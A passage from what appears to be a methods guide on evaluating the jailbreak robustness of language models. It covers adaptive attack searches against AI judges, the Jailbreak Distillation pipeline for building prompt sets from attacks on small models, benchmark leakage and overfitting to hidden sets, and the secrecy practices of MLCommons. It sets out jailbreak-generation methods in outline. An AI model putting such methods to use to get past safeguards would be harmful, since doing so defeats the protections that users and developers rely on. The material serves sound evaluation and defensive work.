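A tester can get some of the benefits of both methods by developing attacks adaptively, freezing them, and scoring them on requests that the attacker hasn't seen. Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, used this design in May 2026. They wanted to know whether a change in prompt layout made AI judges harder to fool. The targets were models grading answers, not models refusing harmful requests, but the same procedure works for jailbreaks:

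1. An attacking model writes one attack, which the researchers apply unchanged to 20 search items.
2. The attacking model sees the success rate and a few responses, and writes another attack, for seven rounds in total.
3. The researchers take the most successful attack and score it on 60 separate transfer items.
4. They repeat the search with three attacking models and six random seeds, which gives 18 searches for each combination of model, task and layout.

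Scoring the winning attack on separate items removes the boost it got from luck during selection. If all seven attacks have a true success rate of 10%, the top scorer will succeed on about 20% of the search items on average, but its expected score on the 60 new items is 10%.

The search had to be repeated because its results varied widely. When GPT-5.4 graded mathematics answers with the simplest layout, the frozen attacks succeeded 28% of the time on average, and the standard deviation between searches was 36 percentage points. Some searches found almost nothing, while others found an attack that nearly always worked. Even with 18 searches, the standard error of the average is about 8.5 points. If a tester ran only one search against each of two safeguards, the difference between the results would mostly reflect chance.

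Zhang and colleagues instead developed attacks on some models and tested them unchanged on others. They ran existing attack methods on four small open models, using 200 HarmBench requests, and selected prompts from the results in several ways. They then tested the selected prompts on ten other models, which form 45 pairs.

| Prompts | Average ASR | Pairs with separate intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain HarmBench requests | 18.4% | 34 |
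| Random choice from the attack pool | 53.1% | 39 |
| Best prompt for each request | 73.3% | 38 |
| Prompts that worked on the most development models | 81.8% | 32 |

Choosing the strongest prompts gave the highest ASR but separated the fewest pairs of models, presumably because many of those prompts worked on nearly every model. A random selection from this pool would be better for comparing models.

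Gros and Gleave's procedure puts equal effort into attacking every target, so it measures how vulnerable each one is to attacks made for it. Zhang and colleagues' procedure produces an ordinary fixed set, which may miss weaknesses that only the new models have.

### Choosing a method

| Decision | Method | Main result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Did an update bring back an old weakness? | Rerun a fixed set | Prompts whose result changed |
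| Which model best resists widely known jailbreaks? | Fixed set written without a target model | Paired gap in ASR, with its interval |
| Which of two safeguards is harder to get around? | Equal automated searches, scored on new requests | Average and spread across searches |
| Does a new defence withstand someone who understands it? | Adaptive attack designed for that defence | Best attack found, with the knowledge and computing power used |
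| Is a model safe enough to release if it could help with weapons? | Specialists and automated searches, with a fixed set as a first check | Effort before the first universal jailbreak, including unsuccessful hours |

Many buyers and developers face more than one of these decisions. This example plan compares Models A and B on a budget of $35,000. It assumes that writers and labelers earn $30 an hour, specialists earn $60, and each response costs ten cents to generate and judge automatically.

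1. Forty writers produce ten prompts each without a target model. Both models receive all 400 prompts and their plain base requests. Two people label every response.
2. An automated attacker runs 18 searches against each model, with seven rounds of 20 requests per search. The tester freezes the best attack from each search and scores it on 60 new requests, against both models.
3. Four specialists spend up to 20 hours on each model. Two start with A and two with B, so that neither model always comes second. A specialist stops when an attack works on 15 of 20 search requests. The tester scores these attacks on the 60 new requests too.
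4. When a developer releases a new version of either model, the tester reruns the fixed set and the 24 strongest frozen attacks, and pays for 40 hours of fresh attacks.

| Step | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the fixed set | 600 hours, including training | $18,000 |
| Running and labelling it | 1,600 responses, two labels each at two minutes per label | $3,360 |
| Automated searches | 5,040 search responses and 4,320 scoring responses | $936 |
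| Specialists | Up to 160 hours and 960 scoring responses | $9,696 |
| One retest | 2,240 responses and 40 specialist hours | $2,624 |
| Total | | $34,616 |

If results on prompts by the same writer have a correlation of 0.05, the 400 prompts give about as much information as 276 independent ones. That is enough to tell an attack success rate of 10% from one of about 18%, even if pairing doesn't help.

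Suppose that A's ASR on the fixed set is 8% and B's is 12%, but specialists find B harder to break. Three of them break A, after 6, 9 and 14 hours, and the fourth gives up after 20. Only one breaks B, after 17 hours, and the other three spend a total of 60 hours without success. That is about one break every 16 hours for A and one in 77 hours for B. If the chance of a break were the same in every hour for both models, at least three of the four breaks would still be of A about 17% of the time. The fixed set is also too small to establish a four-point gap, unless attacks on the two models succeed on many of the same prompts.

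The buyer should then read the three attacks that broke A in the automated searches. If all three use the same technique, A's developer may be able to fix the weakness, and specialists can spend the 40 hours set aside for a retest trying to get around the fix. If they use three different techniques, a single fix is unlikely to help much, and a buyer worried about determined attackers has more reason to prefer B.

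## Keeping a set private, current and comparable over time

A fixed set is worth rerunning on each new model only while its scores still mean the same thing. Prompts can leak into training data, developers can tune models against them, and models can improve until they refuse nearly everything in the set. Each of these lowers the attack success rate, so the rate alone can't show which has happened.

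### How a set decays

Unlike a leaked exam question, a leaked jailbreak prompt has no answer for a model to memorise, and its effect depends on the text around it in the training data. A model trained on the prompt next to a refusal may learn to refuse it, while one trained on a forum post that shows it next to a successful response might learn to comply.

Tuning a model on a prompt set is deliberate and often legitimate. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a training method that uses HarmBench. The researchers disguised HarmBench's requests in several ways and trained each model on 830 to 1,330 cases where it had refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. They also used HarmBench to choose between versions of a model, so they sensibly reported their jailbreak results on other sets. If someone later ran HarmBench on those models, the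 scores would overstate how well they resist jailbreaks.

A test is saturated when it no longer differentiates between high-scoring models, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies. AdvBench's plain requests are an example. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) gives results for eight small models or modes, four of which responded safely at least 99% of the time. On 520 requests, their scores correspond to zero, one, one and five failures. Even the difference between zero and five failures isn't significant in an exact paired test, so the set can't separate any of the four. The other four ranged from 97.3% down to 54.8%, so AdvBench can still rank weaker models. One of the top four was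 Llama 2, which came out in the same month as AdvBench, so saturation doesn't require a leak.

New prompts help to distinguish the causes.

| Cause | Old prompts | New prompts, same techniques | New techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked prompts | ASR falls | Little change | Little change |
| Tuning against the set | ASR falls | ASR falls | Little change |
| Generally safer model | ASR falls | ASR falls | ASR falls |

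To test for a leak, writers can produce a new prompt to match each old one in harm category, technique and approximate length. They can't match the difficulty perfectly, so the tester also needs a model that finished training before anyone published the old prompts. Suppose that on 300 pairs, this older model has an ASR of 20% on the old prompts and 18% on the new ones, while a recent model has 4% and 12%. The difference that points to a leak is (12 − 4) − (18 − 20), or ten points. Treating the four rates as independent gives a 95% interval from 2.4 to 17.6 points. Detecting a five-point effect would take roughly 1,400 pairs, so a test with 300 can reveal only a serious leak.

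Without matching, the result is hard to interpret. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models, which screen requests before a chatbot sees them. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public sets but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. Young suggests that training on public prompts may explain the drop, but the new prompts might also be harder for a model that had seen neither group. Many of them disguised requests as academic research or corporate work, while the largest public collection consisted of jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023. Another model, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, had a gap of only 6.5 points, which is within the margin of error of about eight points that Young gives for the new prompts.

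### Publishing prompts or withholding them

Publishing prompts lets other people find mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues had to read Chu and colleagues' requests to show that many weren't clearly harmful. But published prompts also help attackers, and developers can train models on them.

Keeping the prompts private means readers have to trust the tester. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Ecosystem*, a chapter of its textbook, points out that testers have interests of their own. A company that runs a ranking may also build or invest in one of the models, or may let favoured developers test privately and withdraw bad results. Technical safeguards against cheating by developers don't address these conflicts of interest, which the chapter treats as an unsolved governance problem.

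For the MLCommons jailbreak test, Maple and colleagues publish the scoring rubric, the stages of the judging process and the judge's error rates. They withhold the prompts, code, attack names and judge's instructions, because a developer could tune a model to score well with a known judge. Authorised auditors can see the full records, and a member organisation has already reviewed the attack code.

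They also withhold each model's results by harm category, because they can't yet estimate the margins of error reliably. Child-safety experts told them that results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to it, so they expect to publish those results once the measurements are good enough. For indiscriminate weapons, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than an average over all models.

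The test's weak point is that its base requests come from public practice prompts. Training a model on those prompts would probably reduce harmful responses to the plain requests more than to the disguised ones. This would widen the model's Resilience Gap and make it look less robust to jailbreaks than it is. Maple and colleagues plan to draw the next version's requests from a hidden set instead.

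### How MLCommons handles its hidden prompts

That hidden set is the private half of AILuminate. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers produced more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons then divided them into the practice and official sets. MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists four ways to use them.

| Test | Prompts | Judge | May the developer publish the result? |
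|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Open source | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | Open source | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | Private | No |
| Official | 12,000 | Private | Yes |

Under its benchmarking policy, MLCommons gives developers notice and a practice test before it includes their models. After the official test, developers receive a grade report but no list of the prompts their model failed. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid publishing any unofficial result, so a company can't advertise its practice score.

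MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that its practice and official prompt sets are balanced so that a model should score similarly on both, and asks developers not to train on the practice prompts. Comparing a model's results on the two sets is therefore a way to test for leaks. If a model gives harmful responses to 1% of the practice prompts and 1.5% of the official ones, the gap is about 3.5 standard errors, assuming the prompts are unrelated. MLCommons asks developers to get in touch if their two grades differ significantly. Comparing the rates of harmful responses would be a better check, because there are only five grades and a gap of that size might not change the grade.

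The documentation is also inconsistent about where the demo prompts come from, and MLCommons should correct it. *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes them as a 10% sample of the practice test, while *Technical Users* describes them as a sample of the official test. If the second description were right, a tenth of the hidden prompts would be public.

### Repeat submissions and prompts in transit

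A developer can overfit to a hidden set without seeing its prompts, by submitting several versions of a model and keeping the best result. Suppose it tests 20 equally safe versions on 360 prompts, and each has a true ASR of 10%. If the versions' results were independent, the lowest measured ASR would average about 7%. With three versions, it would average about 8.7%. Versions of one model fail on many of the same prompts, so the real advantage would be smaller, but it would still grow with each submission.

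The simplest remedy is to limit the number of submissions and publish all the scores. Stanford AIMS Lab also mentions the Ladder, a method Blum and Hardt published in 2015. It reports a new score only if that score beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Small lucky gains therefore don't change the reported score, and the developer learns less about the hidden prompts from each submission.

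Testing a hosted model normally means sending the hidden prompts to its developer's servers, where they may end up in logs and later in training data. Contracts can forbid this, but the tester has to trust the developer to comply. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a technical alternative, in which the model runs on the prompts inside a sealed computing environment that neither side can look into.

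OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which the testers could not see the model's weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. The evaluation organisation AVERI tested the model on unreleased MLCommons prompts, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute tested it on its own. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK institute had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2. Sealed testing prevents the developer from logging the prompts, but a developer who learns the scores can still overfit to them through repeat submissions. The tester also needs evidence that the sealed model behaves like the one customers use, including any filters.

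### Jailbreak Distillation

Secrecy can't stop models from outgrowing a set. Zhang and colleagues designed Jailbreak Distillation so that a tester can make a replacement by rerunning a program:

1. Take the 200 plain requests from HarmBench.
2. Run existing attack programs on four small development models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B. Four of the programs write single messages, for example by trying different forms of persuasion, and four write whole conversations. This produces a large pool of candidate prompts.
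3. Count how many of the four development models each candidate breaks.
4. Select 500 candidates as the fixed set.

Zhang and colleagues compared three selection rules with random choice. The first takes the candidates that broke the most development models. The second goes through the requests in turn, taking the best remaining candidate for each. The third combines them, taking the best candidate for every request and then filling the remaining 300 places with the strongest of the rest. The table gives averages over ten other models and the number of their 45 pairs whose intervals did not overlap.

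| Selection rule | Requests included, single messages | Requests that succeeded at least once, single messages | ASR, conversations | Pairs separated, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 95% | 66.7% | 46.0% | 31 |
| Most models broken | 77.5% | 66.9% | 77.5% | 32 |
| Best for each request | 100% | 85.4% | 64.0% | 28 |
| Combined | 100% | 81.0% | 78.1% | 36 |

With single messages, selecting the strongest candidates gave the highest ASR, but models on average complied with no more of the 200 requests than with random selection. The extra successes came from repeated attacks on the same requests, and the set lost 45 requests. The combined rule kept every request with nearly as high an ASR (80.3%), so it is the better choice for most purposes.

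Zhang and colleagues also tried the strongest single messages on 13 models, including larger, newer and specialised ones. They report that more than 60% of the prompts worked on each model, including OpenAI's reasoning model o1. In another test, only 7.0% worked on a specially hardened version of Llama 3 8B. Adding development models and attack programs made the sets more effective. But the method can only recombine what existing attacks find, and FAR.AI's search through known techniques found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest models it tested. A distilled set might therefore be saturated for such models from the start.

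### Are relatives of the development models at a disadvantage?

Selecting prompts that broke Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 could bias the set against other Llama models. To check, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the set without the Llama models and then without the Gemma model.

| Model tested | ASR with relatives in development | ASR without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.8% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, hardened | 7.0% | 5.6% |
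| Gemma 2 27B | 90.2% | 88.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 97.4% | 96.8% |

Only Gemma 2 27B changed rank, from fifth to fourth safest, and Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of significant bias. All four rates fell, as they would if relatives had been at a slight disadvantage. But using fewer development models also makes the prompts weaker in general, so separating the two effects requires a comparison with unrelated models. Three of the four rates were also above 90%, where a bias is hard to detect. A large penalty is therefore unlikely for these models, but a penalty of one or two percentage points could still decide a close comparison.

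The bias can also run the other way. If a developer trains its next model on attacks that broke the last one, the new model will look safer than its rivals on a set made from those attacks. A tester can check for either bias by rebuilding the set with one family left out at a time and reporting how much each model's result changes.

### Whether a rebuilt set gives the same answer

Zhang and colleagues also built a second set that excluded every prompt in the first. The two sets' rankings of ten models had a Kendall's tau of 0.822, meaning that four of the 45 model pairs changed order. This is good agreement for a broad ranking, but the new set can't simply replace the old one in a series of scores. The strongest candidates had already gone into the first set, so the second probably has a lower ASR, and readers might mistake the drop for an improvement in safety.

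The second set also uses the same 200 public requests. New disguises won't help much if models have learned to recognise the underlying requests, which the HarmBench training described earlier could teach them to do. A full renewal therefore needs new base requests too.

### Linking two versions

To continue a series of results with a new version of the prompt set, the tester keeps some old prompts as anchors and runs both versions on the same models. In this invented example, version 1 has 400 prompts. Version 2 keeps 100 of them, chosen at random, and adds 300 new ones.

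| Model | Version 1 | Anchors | New prompts | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 400 (10%) | 10 of 100 | 50 of 300 | 60 of 400 (15%) |
| B | 80 of 400 (20%) | 20 of 100 | 100 of 300 | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| C | 120 of 400 (30%) | 30 of 100 | 138 of 300 | 168 of 400 (42%) |

The same models' ASRs rose by 5, 10 and 12 points, so version 2 is a harder test. Comparing odds, meaning successes divided by failures, is better than subtracting the average rise of nine points, which would turn a score of 6% into −3%. A's odds rose from 40/360 to 60/340, a factor of 1.59. The factors for B and C are 1.71 and 1.69, and the geometric mean of all three is 1.66.

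Model D comes out later and scores 12% on version 2, which is odds of 0.136. Dividing by 1.66 gives odds of 0.082, or 7.6% on version 1. Without the link, D would look worse than A, which scored 10% on version 1, the easier version.

The link has its own error, because another 300 new prompts would have given a different factor. If the models' results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for the factor runs from about 1.3 to 2.1. D's converted score could then be from 6.0% to 9.5%, before adding the uncertainty in D's own result. Each further link adds more error, so it helps to run some old open-weight models on every version and link each version directly to the first.

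Leaked anchors make new models look safer. Model E gives in to 50 of the 300 new prompts, the same number as A, but it has trained on the anchors and gives in to only two of them. Its version 2 score is 13%, which converts to 8.2%, so it appears safer than A, which scored 10%. The error is larger if A, B and C are no longer available and the tester has to rely on the anchors alone. E then appears five times as safe as A, at 2% against 10%.

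A leak can also distort the link. If C had trained on version 1 and given in to only 10% of its prompts, including ten of the anchors, C's factor would be 5.3 instead of 1.69. The mean would rise to 2.4, and D's converted score would fall from 7.6% to 5.3%, even though D had not trained on the prompts. The tester should estimate the link with models that predate any leak, and compare each new model's results on the anchors with its results on the new prompts. If a new model's results don't fit the pattern of the older models, the tester can drop the anchors and compare models on the new prompts only.

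Maple and colleagues use a simpler link, dividing each model's rate by that of a fixed reference model. With A as the reference, B scores 2.0 on both versions, while C scores 3.0 on version 1 and 2.8 on version 2. This works reasonably well as long as harder prompts raise every model's rate in about the same proportion, but all the scores depend on how the reference model responds to the new prompts.

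### What to report

Another team can judge a comparison, and repeat as much of it as secrecy allows, if the report states:

- the threat model, the success criteria and the version of any policy behind them;
- the number of prompts, base requests and writers, the number of prompts for each harm category and technique, how the tester selected them, and which models the writers practised on;
- each model's exact version, test date, system prompt, sampling settings and filters;
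- the attempt rule and the number of responses per request, since Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the order of two attacks;
- the judge's model and instructions, or who may inspect them, with its error rates for each model and the number of human labels behind those rates;
- the successes and failures for each model, the number of successes that each pair of models shares, and the method for calculating intervals, including how it groups related prompts;
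- which prompts are public and since when, whose servers have received the hidden ones, and how many times each developer has submitted a model;
- what changed since the last version and why, with the link between versions and its error.

If the prompts have to stay hidden, the tester can release a table with one row per prompt. Each row would give the result for each model, along with code numbers for the writer, base request and technique. Other teams could then rerun the paired tests and check the grouping without seeing any attack text. The tester could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompt file (a short code that changes if anyone edits the file), so that an auditor could confirm that the prompts weren't changed after the tester saw the scores.
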